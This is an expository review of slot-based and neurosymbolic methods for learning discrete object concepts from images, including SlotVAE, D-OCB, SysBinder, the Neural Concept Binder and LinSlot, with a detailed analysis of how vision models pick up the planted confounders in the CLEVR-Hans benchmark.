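L_recon is the reconstruction error and L_KL keeps the distributions close to a standard one; both apply to every image. The other three terms measure errors in the attributes, the position and the presence score, and apply only to labelled images, after Hungarian matching. The first two terms alone would not make the model store colour in the colour block, so the few labels have to link each block to the attribute it is named after.

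Tiwari and colleagues trained SlotVAE on CLEVR, varying the share of images that had labels. The table shows its accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs, and the accuracy expected from random guessing.

| Labelled images | Shape | Colour | Size | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33 | 13 | 50 | 50 |
| 1% (700) | 71.4 | 21.8 | 88.1 | 83.6 |
| 5% (3,500) | 80.8 | 44.5 | 96.1 | 90.4 |
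| 15% (10,500) | 84.1 | 78.7 | 97.4 | 94.1 |
| 100% (70,000) | 93.1 | 91.4 | 98.8 | 96.8 |

With 700 labelled images, the model names size and material fairly well but colour hardly better than chance. Colour has eight values, so each appears on far fewer labelled objects, but Tiwari and colleagues say colour is harder because it varies more in appearance. Colour matters most for the gray cube, because nobody can discover a colour shortcut in a table whose colours are mostly wrong.

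Errors also add up across a row. If they were independent, the model trained with 1% of the labels would get all four attributes right for only about 11% of objects, the one with 15% for about 61%, and the one with all the labels for about 81%. The last figure looks worse than the 94.3% from 2020, although that is average precision, a different measure.

### From symbols to rules

Once trained, SlotVAE discards slots with a presence score below 0.5 and turns the rest into logical statements. Tiwari and colleagues passed the statements to four methods that learn rules from examples. Popper, a system for *inductive logic programming*, searches for a logic program that accepts the positive examples and rejects the negative ones. The others were a decision tree, a Bayesian network and the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner, which reasons with a neural network.

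More complex rules needed more labels. Popper learned "contains a yellow sphere" from the model's symbols with 1% of the labels. For "a large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere", it ran out of time at 1% but succeeded at about 25%. "A blue sphere in front of a yellow cube" also requires accurate object positions, and Popper failed to learn it at 25% but succeeded at 75%.

In a larger comparison, all four learners received symbols from a model trained with 15% of the labels. The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if there are no false positives or false negatives.

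| Rule | Popper | Decision tree | Decision tree, true object lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| A large red sphere | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| A blue sphere and a yellow cube | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Exactly two metal objects | 0.00 | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| All spheres are blue | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.84 |

Popper's perfect scores probably show that it found the right rule, not that the whole system classified every image correctly. The model gets about a fifth of the colours wrong, so even the correct rule should mislabel some images when it runs on the extracted symbols. Popper's zeros are not due to the extractor, since it also scored 0 on those two rules with the true object lists. The extractor did lower the decision tree's score on the counting rule, because the tree was perfect with the true lists.

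### When the images change

Tiwari and colleagues also tested whether SlotVAE's concepts carry over to a different kind of image. Without further training, they mostly did not. A model trained on CLEVR and then fine-tuned on CLEVR-Tex, which has similar scenes with textured surfaces, reached 91% accuracy for shape and 98.5% for size but only 22% for colour. A model trained on CLEVR-Tex and then fine-tuned on CLEVR reached about 90% for all attributes. Training first on varied surfaces seems to teach the model more about colour than training first on uniform ones.

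Dimensionality had a similar effect. A model trained on a flat, two-dimensional version of CLEVR adapted to the ordinary three-dimensional scenes, whereas one trained on the ordinary scenes performed very poorly on the flat version.

In the most practical test, models trained on HAM10000, a collection of skin lesion photographs, had to tell malignant from benign lesions in a separate melanoma dataset without further training. With 1% of the labels, SlotVAE reached 74.7% on the new dataset, compared with 69.5% for DINOv2, a large pretrained image model. The advantage in generalisation that Tiwari and colleagues claim is narrow. On HAM10000 itself, SlotVAE scored 65.7% and DINOv2 81.5%, and with 15% to 50% of the labels DINOv2 was better on both datasets. With 75%, SlotVAE matched DINOv2 on HAM10000 but remained slightly behind on the new dataset. SlotVAE's accuracy on the new dataset also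 fell to 64.0% with 15% of the labels, which should not have happened if the 74.7% reflected better concepts.

On the lesion data, nearly every model scored close to 0 on the rule "melanoma on the back" with up to half of the labels, because the models rarely identified the body part correctly. A VAE without slots reached an F1 of about 0.9 with 75% of the labels. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that slot models have trouble learning the body part because it is a property of the whole image, and these models divide the image into regions. They name rules that combine several concepts as the main unsolved problem, since one unreliable concept is enough to make the whole rule unreliable.

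### What D-OCB changes

The same three researchers followed SlotVAE with the Dynamic Orthogonal Concept Bottleneck, or D-OCB. It keeps the slots, blocks, reconstruction and Hungarian matching, but changes how the blocks learn in three ways.

SlotVAE learns a variance for every image. With few labels, according to Tiwari and colleagues, the reconstruction loss can exploit this freedom until the blocks hold little more than noise. D-OCB instead sets one noise level per concept on the labelled images and then freezes it:

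z_c = μ_c(x) + σ_c ⊙ ε,

where μ_c(x) is the content of block c for image x, σ_c the fixed noise level and ε random noise.

SlotVAE also penalises correlations between blocks, so that the colour block does not carry information about shape. This suits CLEVR, where colour and shape are independent, but it suits other data less well. The SlotVAE paper notes that concepts people care about often occur together, as "apple" and "red" do. In confounded training images, "gray" and "large cube" also occur together.

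After the first 30 training passes through the data, D-OCB resizes the blocks by moving eight dimensions at a time from concepts it already predicts well to those it predicts less well.

D-OCB can also use a pretrained DINO network as its encoder. The table compares the two models' percentage accuracy on CLEVR, for colour and averaged over the four attributes.

| Labelled images | SlotVAE: colour | SlotVAE: mean | D-OCB: colour | D-OCB: mean | D-OCB with DINO: colour | D-OCB with DINO: mean |
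|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 22 | 66 | 28 | 64 | 37 | 77 |
| 5% | 44 | 78 | 58 | 81 | 75 | 91 |
| 15% | 79 | 89 | 84 | 90 | 85 | 94 |

With an ordinary encoder, D-OCB is better at colour than SlotVAE, but their means are about the same. The pretrained encoder, DINO, brings a larger gain. Tiwari and colleagues also gave DINO to a slot-based VAE without D-OCB's changes. With 1% of the labels, this model reached a mean of 75.3%, compared with 77.1% for D-OCB, a difference smaller than the variation between training runs. With 15% of the labels, D-OCB led more clearly, with 93.8% to the other model's 89.2%.

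For skin lesions, the D-OCB paper compares D-OCB's accuracy with the older model's F1 scores, which makes the improvement look larger than it is. A system that always predicts "no" for a rare condition, such as melanoma on the back, has high accuracy but an F1 of 0.

Tiwari and colleagues note that D-OCB users must still set the maximum number of slots by hand. They also note that compressing each object into a few blocks loses fine detail, which can hurt performance on highly textured images.

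### Correct names and the wrong rule

Labels tie each entry in the table to its name, but they do not determine which entries the predictor uses. Stammer and colleagues trained their extractor with complete labels from unconfounded images, yet their neural predictor's accuracy fell from 98.6% on confounded validation images to 81.7% on test images without the confounder.

D-OCB did much better on the same benchmark with a different predictor. Tiwari and colleagues passed its concepts to *differentiable inductive logic programming* (DILP), which learns logical rules by gradient descent. With a DINO encoder and labels for 5% of the confounded training images, the system reached 98.2% training accuracy and 97.0% test accuracy on CLEVR-Hans3, the three-class version. With labels for 1%, or 90 images, test accuracy averaged 71.2% and varied widely between runs. With an ordinary encoder and labels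 for 1% of the images, it reached 35.3%, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Because that system had learned almost nothing, its training and test accuracy differed by less than one point.

The resistance to confounders is more likely to come from the kind of predictor than from separating perception from reasoning. Tiwari and colleagues credit the separation, but Stammer and colleagues had also trained their extractor separately. Given the true object lists, DILP classified every CLEVR-Hans3 test image correctly, although the narrower rule with "gray" would also have fitted the training images. DILP may favour the intended rule because that rule is shorter, or because of the candidate rules DILP starts from.

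## Discovering discrete concepts without labels

Some methods use no concept labels and instead search the slots for values that recur across many objects. A person then only has to work out what each recurring value stands for.

### Why a slot is not a list of concepts

Even when a slot holds only the gray cube, the model can spread the cube's attributes over the slot's whole vector, so that painting the cube red would change most of the vector's entries. The reconstruction loss doesn't prevent this because the decoder can adapt to any arrangement.

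Suppose a slot had only two numbers, *a* for an object's size and *b* for its brightness, and both varied independently according to the same bell curve. Another model might instead store (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, each of which mixes size and brightness. Its decoder could recover *a* and *b* exactly, so both models would rebuild every image equally well. The new numbers would also be independent and follow the same bell curve, so nothing in the unlabelled images could show which model had separated size from brightness. Unsupervised methods therefore need some built-in assumption about what attributes are like, as Gandhi and colleagues note.

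A slot's numbers are also continuous, whereas a rule such as "a large cube and a large cylinder" needs discrete values. A network that has to choose between discrete values is difficult to train, because a small change in the input usually leaves the choice unchanged, which gives gradient descent no signal about how to improve.

### Building slots from blocks: SysBinder

*Neural Systematic Binder* (Singh, Kim and Ahn, 2022) addresses the mixing of attributes. Its method, SysBinder, divides each slot into M blocks of d numbers. Ideally, each block holds at most one attribute, and each attribute is held in a single block. SlotVAE has the same layout but uses labels to determine which block is for colour, whereas SysBinder has to learn which block holds which attribute without labels.

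Each round starts with ordinary slot attention, which gives slot n a weighted average uₙ. SysBinder then cuts uₙ into M equal segments and updates every block from its own segment alone:

sₙ,ₘ ← GRUₘ(sₙ,ₘ, uₙ,ₘ).

After another small network has refined the result, the block passes through a bottleneck. Each block position m has a memory of K learned vectors called *prototypes*, p₁, …, p_K, which all objects share. SysBinder replaces the block with a weighted mixture of them:

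sₙ,ₘ ← Σₖ wₖ pₖ, where wₖ = exp(sₙ,ₘ · pₖ / √d) / Σₗ exp(sₙ,ₘ · pₗ / √d).

Suppose a colour block has two numbers and two prototypes, (2, 0) for gray and (0, 2) for red. If the update leaves the gray cube's block at (1.5, 0.5), its scores are 2.12 for gray and 0.71 for red. The weights are then 0.80 and 0.20, and the new block is (1.61, 0.39), slightly closer to the gray prototype. The real model has 64 prototypes per block and runs three rounds. It uses either 8 blocks of 256 numbers or 16 blocks of 128.

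The bottleneck probably separates attributes because it limits what one block can express. A block holding both colour and shape would need a different mixture for each of CLEVR's 24 combinations, while separate blocks would need only eight for colour and three for shape. This intuition is unproven, but the experiments fit it. When Singh and colleagues removed the bottleneck, the model found objects just as well and its slots were just as informative about their attributes, but the attributes were much less cleanly divided among the blocks. Sharing one set of prototypes across all blocks did only a little harm. They conclude that it is important for each block to go through its update and its bottleneck independently.

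The decoder also matters, as SysBinder's blocks separated attributes far less well with a spatial broadcast decoder. In SysBinder, a separate network first turns the image into 1,024 discrete tokens, one for each 4 × 4 square of pixels. The decoder, a Transformer, learns to predict these tokens, rather than pixels, in sequence from the blocks. A small network before the decoder lets the blocks of the same slot exchange information, so that the decoder can tell which colour goes with which shape.

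Singh and colleagues tested SysBinder on three variants of CLEVR. CLEVR-Easy varies only colour, shape and position, CLEVR-Hard has 137 colours, and CLEVR-Tex has textured objects and backgrounds in 57 materials. They used DCI scores to measure how cleanly the representations separated known attributes. On CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, SysBinder's scores for disentanglement (one attribute per block) and completeness (one block per attribute) were nearly twice those of earlier models, including slot attention and IODINE. On CLEVR-Tex, one block had similar vectors for all spheres despite their very different surfaces. Swapping the block for an attribute such as colour between two objects and decoding the result exchanged that attribute and left the rest of the scene unchanged.

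The number of blocks still has to be chosen in advance. Four blocks were too few for the three attributes of CLEVR-Easy, and results levelled off between 8 and 16. A model with that many blocks can store one attribute in several of them. Singh and colleagues also say that the separation is still far from perfect.

SysBinder doesn't produce symbols either. Its weights usually spread over several prototypes, so a block can take on any mixture of them. That makes the model flexible, but a logic program can't use a block that is 80% one prototype and 20% another.

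### From blocks to codes: the Neural Concept Binder

In *Neural Concept Binder*, Stammer, Wüst and colleagues (2024) train SysBinder with continuous blocks and make the blocks discrete only after training, so no gradient has to pass through a discrete choice.

The method trains SysBinder on unlabelled images, then feeds it images of single objects. From each image it keeps the slot with the highest attention value and discards the others, which hold background or nothing. In 2,000 images, this rule agreed with the true object masks 99.45% of the time. Each remaining slot supplies one vector per block, and HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm, groups the vectors of each block separately.

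HDBSCAN finds dense groups of points separated by sparse regions. It merges points into larger groups, starting where they are densest, and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of densities. Unlike k-means, it does not require the number of clusters in advance, but it does require a minimum cluster size and the number of neighbours a point must have nearby for its surroundings to count as dense. Stammer and colleagues tried values from 5 to 100 for both settings and chose among them using a score that favours dense, well-separated clusters and also requires no labels.

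Each cluster becomes a concept. The method stores the average of the cluster's vectors and some typical members, called exemplars, together with the cluster's number. The stored pairs for block j form its *retrieval corpus*:

Rⱼ = {(e₁, v₁), (e₂, v₂), …},

where each e is a stored vector and v the number of its concept. To describe a new object, the model compares its block vector z with all the stored vectors for that block and takes the number of the nearest one:

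c = v_l, where l minimises ‖e_l − z‖.

### The code of a gray cube

A model for the full CLEVR scenes has 16 blocks, which Stammer and colleagues label A to P. When an image contains a large gray cube, slot attention first gathers the cube's patches into one slot, and SysBinder divides that slot into 16 vectors. The lookup then runs once per block. For block C, it might go like this, with distances made up for illustration:

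| Stored entry in block C | Concept | Distance from the cube's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Average of cluster 4 | C4 | 0.10 |
| Exemplar from cluster 4 | C4 | 0.25 |
| Exemplar from cluster 7 | C7 | 0.90 |
| Average of cluster 2 | C2 | 1.10 |

The nearest entry belongs to cluster 4, so the cube gets C4. The other blocks work the same way, and the complete code is a row of 16 such symbols.

In one trained model, a classifier recognised images of large gray cubes by five of these symbols: C4, H5, K5, O13 and P6. A person had to look at example objects to work out what the symbols meant. C4, O13 and P6 stood for gray, K5 stood for large, and H5 covered both red and gray objects. None of the five stood for cube. Block B of the same model encoded shape, and B4 meant cube, so the full code of a large gray cube should also contain B4.

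SysBinder can store colour in several blocks, and HDBSCAN can split one colour into several clusters. The code is therefore more repetitive than a row of the table in the first section, which has one entry for colour.

### Inspecting and revising the concepts

The simplest way to find out what concept C4 means is to look at its exemplars, or at other images that received C4. To understand why an object got H5 rather than H1, a person can compare examples of both. The distances between stored vectors also show which concepts the model represents as similar. If two concepts are close together but their objects look different, SysBinder has probably not separated the attributes well.

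Examples alone can mislead. If every exemplar of a concept happened to be both large and gray, nobody could tell which property the concept stood for. To help settle this, a person can replace one block of an object with a stored vector from another concept and have the decoder redraw the scene. In a model trained on CLEVR-Easy, replacing block 2 with a vector from a different concept changed the object's shape, while a vector from the same concept left it unchanged.

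Most corrections are edits to the retrieval corpus and require no retraining:

- To merge two concepts, for example two clusters that both mean purple, a person gives the entries of one cluster the number of the other.
- To delete a concept, a person removes its entries. Objects that used to match them then get the nearest remaining concept. A single misplaced exemplar can go in the same way.
- To add a concept, a person picks some example objects and stores their block vectors under a new number.

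If deleting unwanted concepts left only one in a block, every object would receive that concept, and the block would no longer distinguish between objects. When only one concept in a block is useful, Stammer and colleagues therefore pool the unwanted ones into a single "everything else" concept.

One test, run on only one trained model, tried both merging and adding concepts for position. The corpus had no concepts for "left" and "right", although SysBinder's blocks contained the objects' positions. Merging the existing position concepts into two groups, or replacing them with chosen examples of left and right, allowed a classifier to classify objects by side. Editing the corpus cannot repair a block whose vectors mix several attributes, so SysBinder itself then needs further training.

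In the main test of revision, Stammer and colleagues simulated a person's corrections by training a decision tree to predict the true object properties from the codes and deleting the concepts that the tree hardly used. This improved the model's performance on a set of visual puzzles. Corrections from the language model GPT-4 helped when the puzzles came with few examples but mostly did harm when there were more, because GPT-4 described the objects inconsistently and removed or merged too many concepts. The simulated corrections relied on the correct labels, so the improvement shows what well-informed corrections can achieve, but it is less clear how well a person would do by looking at exemplars.

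### How much information the codes keep

Replacing a slot's 2,048 continuous numbers with 16 symbols discards a great deal of information. To test whether the lost information mattered, Stammer and colleagues trained decision trees to predict an object's shape, colour, size and material from its code. They varied the number of labelled examples and compared the results with those from SysBinder's continuous blocks and from other methods of obtaining discrete blocks.

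Two of the alternatives also start from SysBinder. One trains it as usual and then picks a single prototype for each block. The other gradually sharpens the prototype weights during training, so that one prototype gets most of the weight. The *Neural Language of Thought Model* (NLOTM) is a separate system that learns discrete codes during training. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions on CLEVR, averaged over the four attributes and three trained models.

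| Labelled examples | Continuous blocks | Neural Concept Binder | SysBinder, one prototype picked afterwards | SysBinder, gradually sharpened | NLOTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 98.9 | 97.3 | 86.2 | 88.9 | 54.1 |
| 200 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 81.1 | 83.2 | 50.2 |
| 50 | 93.3 | 94.7 | 61.7 | 68.8 | 43.6 |
| 20 | 79.1 | 88.6 | 49.8 | 58.6 | 41.5 |

With 2,000 examples, the Neural Concept Binder's codes are almost as good as the continuous blocks and much better than the other discrete codes. A variant that forced SysBinder to choose a single prototype from the start of training scored 36.5% however many examples the trees had. That is the average expected from guessing among three shapes, eight colours, two sizes and two materials, so this model seems to have learned nothing, which illustrates why the Neural Concept Binder postpones the discrete choice.

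The codes had their clearest advantage with 20 examples, where they beat the continuous blocks by more than nine points. On CLEVR-Easy the gap was larger, at 94.2% to 64.9%. One likely reason is that a decision tree splits the data on one number at a time. Among 2,048 numbers, some will separate 20 objects by colour purely by chance, which is much less likely with 16 symbols. A different kind of classifier might make better use of the continuous blocks, so the advantage may partly come from the choice of decision trees.

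The accuracy of Stammer and colleagues' codes on CLEVR falls from 97.3% to 88.6% with only 1% of the examples, so their description of accuracy as nearly constant is generous for this dataset. Some loss is unavoidable with so few labels. If the eight colours are equally common, nearly half of all random samples of 20 objects lack at least one colour, and a classifier can't learn to predict a colour without labelled examples of it.

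The codes are also less restrictive than the comparison of 16 values with 2,048 suggests. Most blocks in the CLEVR models had up to 50 concepts, and a few had many more. A code of 16 symbols with 50 options each can carry about 90 bits, while the 96 combinations of shape, colour, size and material need fewer than 7. The codes therefore have plenty of room for other information, such as position.

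How the method forms its clusters matters mainly when labels are scarce. Replacing HDBSCAN with k-means left accuracy unchanged with 2,000 examples but lowered it to 73.5% with 20. HDBSCAN's default settings did slightly better than those Stammer and colleagues had chosen by search, reaching 90.5% with 20 examples. This suggests that the score they used to rate clusters was not ideal. Storing exemplars as well as averages raised accuracy with 20 examples from 87.6% to 88.6% on CLEVR and from 90.5% to 94.2% on CLEVR-Easy. Taking a majority vote among several nearest entries did not raise it further.

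The quality of the codes also depends on SysBinder. When Stammer and colleagues trained it for only 50 passes through the data, accuracy with 20 examples dropped to 83.5%.

### Attributes as directions: LinSlot

SysBinder's equal segments assume that every attribute takes up the same amount of space in a slot. Gandhi and colleagues drop this assumption in LinSlot and leave the slots whole. They assume instead that a slot is a sum of contributions from its attributes:

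s = f₁(c₁) + f₂(c₂) + … + f_M(c_M) + b + noise.

Here cⱼ is the block for attribute j, fⱼ is a learned function that translates it into the slot's space, and b is a constant. If this holds, changing one attribute always shifts the slot by the same vector, whatever the other attributes are:

s(red cube) − s(gray cube) = s(red cylinder) − s(gray cylinder).

The shape's contribution and b cancel out, leaving the step from gray to red plus noise. Gandhi and colleagues call this step a *delta direction*.

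They first checked whether existing slot models behave this way. For each test, they rendered two pairs of images. In each pair, one object changed in a single attribute, for example from gray to red. Both pairs showed the same change, but on different objects. They then compared the two resulting shifts in the model's representation by *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles. As a baseline, they compared shifts from changes to different attributes.

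| Slot model | Dataset | Same change | Different attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot attention | CLEVR-Easy | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Slot attention | CLEVR-Hard | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Slot Diffusion | CLEVR-Tex | 0.64 | 0.17 |
| CODA | MOVi-C | 0.22 | 0.10 |

The same change produces similar shifts, but the sum is only an approximation. A cosine similarity of 0.66 corresponds to an angle of about 49 degrees, while a perfect sum without noise would give zero. The effect is weak on the more realistic MOVi-C scenes. Gandhi and colleagues attribute this to slots that cover too much or too little of an object.

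The directions are still good enough for editing. Adding a shift measured on one object to another object's slot changed the corresponding attribute when the decoder redrew the scene. Changes to different attributes also took up different numbers of dimensions, which supports the objection to equal segments. On CLEVR-Hard, colour changes occupied roughly 7 of the slot's 192 dimensions and size changes roughly 3.

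### Extracting blocks by competition

LinSlot turns a slot into blocks by applying the idea behind slot attention within the slot. In *block attention*, blocks compete for parts of the slot.

The model learns 192 directions u₁, …, u₁₉₂ and projects the slot onto each of them:

vₖ = (s · uₖ) uₖ.

A softmax over the blocks divides each projection among them. Each block averages its shares, a GRU and a small network update the block, and a mixture of prototypes replaces the result, as in SysBinder. After three rounds, the colour block should have gathered the directions that encode colour, wherever they lie in the slot.

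Gandhi and colleagues first train the slots alone and then add the blocks. The loss in this second phase is

L = L_image + λ Σᵢ ‖sᵢ − ŝᵢ‖,

where L_image is the reconstruction error and ŝᵢ is slot i rebuilt as a sum from its blocks. Half of the slots passed to the decoder are rebuilt ones, so the blocks have to retain what is necessary to draw the object.

In its standard configuration, LinSlot scored 0.97 for disentanglement, 0.73 for completeness and 0.96 for informativeness, each out of 1. Informativeness is how accurately classifiers predict the attributes from the representation. The scores suggest that most blocks encode only one attribute, but that an attribute often occupies more than one block, as gray does in the cube's code. Gandhi and colleagues do not name the dataset they used for these scores. When they trained slots and blocks together from the start, disentanglement fell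 to 0.85 and completeness to 0.60. Removing the GRU and the small network made a negligible difference, even though SysBinder depends on them.

LinSlot scored higher than SysBinder on disentanglement and completeness on CLEVR-Easy and CLEVR-Hard, and about the same as the best method on CLEVR-Tex. Its informativeness was lower than the best method's on CLEVR-Hard and CLEVR-Tex, but a variant whose decoder works directly from the blocks closed that gap.

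### When the blocks are the true attributes

Gandhi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution of the slots determines the blocks. Two models that produce the same distribution must then have the same blocks, except for their order and simple shifts and changes of scale. The proof takes the slots as given and assumes the following:

- A slot is a sum of contributions, as above, and each fⱼ is piecewise affine, which means that it consists of straight pieces.
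- The attributes vary independently of one another.
- The values of each attribute j form a mixture of Kⱼ bell curves, for example one for each colour.
- All blocks together have no more numbers than the slot.
- No attribute has exactly as many values as two others multiplied together.

The mixture removes the ambiguity in the earlier example of size and brightness. With a single bell curve for each attribute, the sum and difference were as independent as the original numbers. If size and brightness each had two typical values, the objects would form four clusters at the corners of a square. Taking the sum and difference would turn this square on its corner, so knowing the sum would reveal something about the difference. An earlier theorem by Kivva and colleagues generalizes this reasoning to recover the individual numbers, but not how they group into blocks.

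The last condition concerns how numbers are grouped into blocks. Suppose a block in one model combined numbers from the colour and shape blocks of another. With eight colours and three shapes, it would need 24 bell curves. No attribute in CLEVR has 24 values, so the two models could not have the same distribution. CLEVR's counts of eight, three, two and two meet the condition for every choice of three attributes. The argument's weak point is its assumption that the combined block has all 24 bell curves even if it contains only some of the numbers from each source. Those numbers alone might not distinguish all the colours or shapes.

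The theorem also does not apply to the models in the experiments. They have 8 or 16 blocks of 192 numbers, at least 1,536 in total, while a slot has only 192. Gandhi and colleagues take the small differences between their training runs as a sign that the analysis works, but the theorem can't explain that stability because the models violate its conditions.

### What each method assumes

All three methods replace labels with assumptions about attributes, and these fit some attributes better than others. SysBinder assumes that an attribute can fit into a fixed-size segment that the model refines independently of the other segments. The Neural Concept Binder makes the same assumption and also assumes that the values of an attribute form separate clusters. The second assumption suits shape, which has three distinct values in CLEVR, but position varies continuously. Some of the blocks with unusually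 many concepts held positions. Natural colours, which shade into one another, could pose the same problem.

LinSlot does not use separate segments, but it relies on additivity, which holds only roughly even in simple scenes. Its blocks are still mixtures of prototypes, so it does not produce discrete codes. The Neural Concept Binder's clustering and lookup need only a vector per block, so they could in principle run on LinSlot's blocks, but Gandhi and colleagues did not test this combination.

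Independence is the assumption most easily broken when the training data contain a confounder. Stammer and colleagues trained the Neural Concept Binder on ordinary CLEVR scenes, which have no such confounder. If an extractor instead learned from images in which every large cube was gray, it could store "large gray cube" as a single value and still rebuild every image perfectly. Other objects in many colours would make this less likely, because the model would need a general way to represent colour to rebuild them. Without such objects, unlabelled images would not push the model to represent "gray" and "cube" as separate concepts.

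## How CLEVR-Hans tests for shortcuts, and what models do on it

To build CLEVR-Hans, Stammer and colleagues ran CLEVR's image generator with two sets of class rules, one for the training and validation images and one for the test images. Only the first set includes the planted correlations, such as the one involving the gray cube. A model that relies on one of these correlations should therefore do well on the validation images and worse on the test images.

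The dataset comes in two versions, CLEVR-Hans3 with three classes and CLEVR-Hans7 with seven. Each class has 3,000 training, 750 validation and 750 test images, so CLEVR-Hans3 has 13,500 images and CLEVR-Hans7 has 31,500.

### The three class rules

| Class of CLEVR-Hans3 | Rule | Training and validation images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always gray | The large cube has a random colour |
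| 2 | A small sphere and a small metal cube | The small sphere is always metal | The small sphere is metal or rubber |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | No confounder | No change |

Class 2 is easy to misread because metal appears in it twice. According to the repository that Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting published with the images, the cube's metal is part of the rule and the sphere's metal is the confounder. A model that ignored material altogether would avoid the shortcut but could not apply the rule.

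Papers sometimes misstate the rules. For example, Stammer and colleagues' Neural Concept Binder paper describes class 1 as requiring the large cube to be gray, but the gray color is the shortcut and not part of the intended rule.

The remaining objects in a scene are random, but no image may satisfy the rules of two classes. An image in class 2 can include a large cube or a large cylinder, for example, but not both. Large gray cubes therefore also occur outside class 1.

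### Positions and counting in CLEVR-Hans7

CLEVR-Hans7 keeps the three classes above, as its classes 1, 2 and 7, and adds four others:

- Class 3 has a small cyan object in front of two red objects. In the training and validation images, the cyan object is always a small cube. In the test images it can have any shape and size.
- Class 4 has at least five small objects, including a green, a brown and a purple one. It has no confounder.
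- Class 5 has three spheres in the left half of the image. One in ten of its images also has three metal cylinders in the right half.
- Class 6 has three metal cylinders in the right half.

These rules require a model to count objects and to know where they are, both within the image and relative to each other.

Stammer and colleagues say that four of this version's classes are confounded, but they describe a change between training and test images for only three. The test images of class 3 can contain a large cyan object, although the class rule requires a small one. Class 5 images with metal cylinders also fully satisfy the rule for class 6, so even a model that had learned every rule would still need to learn which class takes precedence. This overlap affects about 75 of the 5,250 test images.

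### Why a corner patch is easier to diagnose

In Decoy-MNIST, an earlier confounded dataset, each image of a handwritten digit has a coloured patch in a corner that reveals the label. If a network uses the patch, a heatmap highlights the corner, where there is no digit. The mistake is easy to see, and a single correction, telling the network to ignore the corners, works for all ten digits.

Stammer and colleagues list five earlier datasets with confounders. In four of them, the confounder occupies its own part of the image, as the patch does. The fifth is the set of coloured digits described in the first section. The gray cube poses the same problem as those digits, because a heatmap should highlight the cube whether or not the model's prediction depends on the cube being gray.

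Stammer and colleagues trained a ResNet34, a convolutional network, on images reduced from 320 × 480 to 128 × 128 pixels. At that size, the last layers of a standard ResNet34 divide the image into only 4 × 4 cells, so the researchers removed the final block to get finer heatmaps. The heatmaps still did not show whether the network had learned that class 1 requires two objects. When the researchers also trained the network to focus on the correct objects, its heatmaps improved, but its test accuracy rose only from 70.3% to 70.8%.

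### The validation-test gap in numbers

The *validation-test gap* is a model's accuracy on the confounded validation images minus its accuracy on the test images without the confounder. All classes have the same number of test images, so overall test accuracy is the average of the class accuracies. This makes it easy to calculate how much a given shortcut should lower test accuracy.

Take a model that requires a gray cube for class 1 and is otherwise perfect. It makes no mistakes on the validation images. If the eight colours are equally common in the test images, it recognises one in eight images of class 1, and its test accuracy is

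(1/8 + 1 + 1) / 3 = 70.8%.

The same calculation works for the metal sphere, assuming half of the test spheres are metal. The table gives the expected test accuracy, in percent, of four rules that all score 100% on the validation images.

| What the model requires | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The intended rules | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A gray cube in class 1 | 12.5 | 100 | 100 | 70.8 |
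| A metal sphere in class 2 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 83.3 |
| Both | 12.5 | 50 | 100 | 54.2 |

The convolutional network scored 99.6% on the validation images and 70.3% on the test images. This 29.2-point gap matches that of the imaginary model that requires a gray cube.

Stammer and colleagues report in their appendix that the network correctly classified 12% of the test images in class 1, 97% in class 2 and 100% in class 3. These figures are very close to the second row of the table, and they rule out other ways of reaching an overall score of about 70%, such as getting 70% of every class right.

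The 12% figure also makes a looser colour rule unlikely. If the network had assigned an image to class 1 whenever it contained a gray object, it would have recognised more than half of class 1, because a scene with three to ten randomly coloured objects contains at least one gray object about 56% of the time. The network seems to have required the large cube itself to be gray. But the appendix doesn't report results by the cube's colour, so it doesn't confirm that the 12% of images the network recognised were the ones with gray cubes.

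The 97% for class 2 may not mean that the network learned that class's rule, because the network has to assign every image to one of the three classes. It could score well on class 2 by detecting a large gray cube and the two coloured spheres of class 3, and assigning everything else to class 2. The network put 71% of the class 1 test images in class 2, which fits this explanation, but it also put 16% in class 3. That share should have been close to zero if class 2 were purely a default.

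### Why naming the concepts did not remove the shortcut

With ordinary training, Stammer and colleagues' slot-based model scored 98.6% on the validation images and 81.7% on the test images. The gap shrank from 29.2 to 16.8 points, but the model still recognised only 53.0% of the test images in class 1. If it recognised all the images with gray cubes, it recognised fewer than half of those with cubes in other colours.

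Even with a correct table of objects, the predictor has to learn from the labels which entries define the class, and in the training images "gray" is very good evidence for class 1. As an illustration, suppose that half of the images in classes 2 and 3 contain one large cube in a random colour:

| Feature | Images in class 1 | Images in classes 2 and 3 | Share that belongs to class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
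| A large cube | 3,000 | 3,000 | 50% |
| A large gray cube | 3,000 | 375 | 89% |

With the intended rule, the predictor has to combine two objects to do better than 50%, but with the colour it gets to 89% from one object. It can reach 100% by also requiring the cylinder. The colour is then unnecessary, but using it does no harm on any training image, so the training loss doesn't push the predictor to drop it.

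The same applies to choosing between trained models. In each run, Stammer and colleagues kept the version with the lowest loss on the validation images. Those images also contain the confounder, so a version that relied on it was at no disadvantage. Using the test images to choose would have invalidated the test.

One proposed explanation for the slot-based model's higher test accuracy is that its table of object attributes makes the relevant attributes more evident. In pixels, a large gray area is probably easier to detect than the shape of a cube. In the table, "gray" and "cube" are single entries and equally easy to read, so colour is no longer the easier feature, although it is still correlated with the class.

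Making attributes easy to read can also lead a network to use a confounder it would otherwise miss. In the appendix, the slot-based model recognised 92% of class 2 images, compared with 97% for the convolutional network. The slot-based model may have relied slightly on the sphere's material, which is hard to see in a small image but has its own entry in the model's attribute table. The difference is small and could equally come from errors in that table.

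The slot-based model's results also varied widely between training runs. The 53.0% for class 1 is an average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 9.6 points. The appendix lists 72% for that class, presumably from one of the better runs. Two models trained the same way on the same images can therefore depend on the confounder to quite different degrees.

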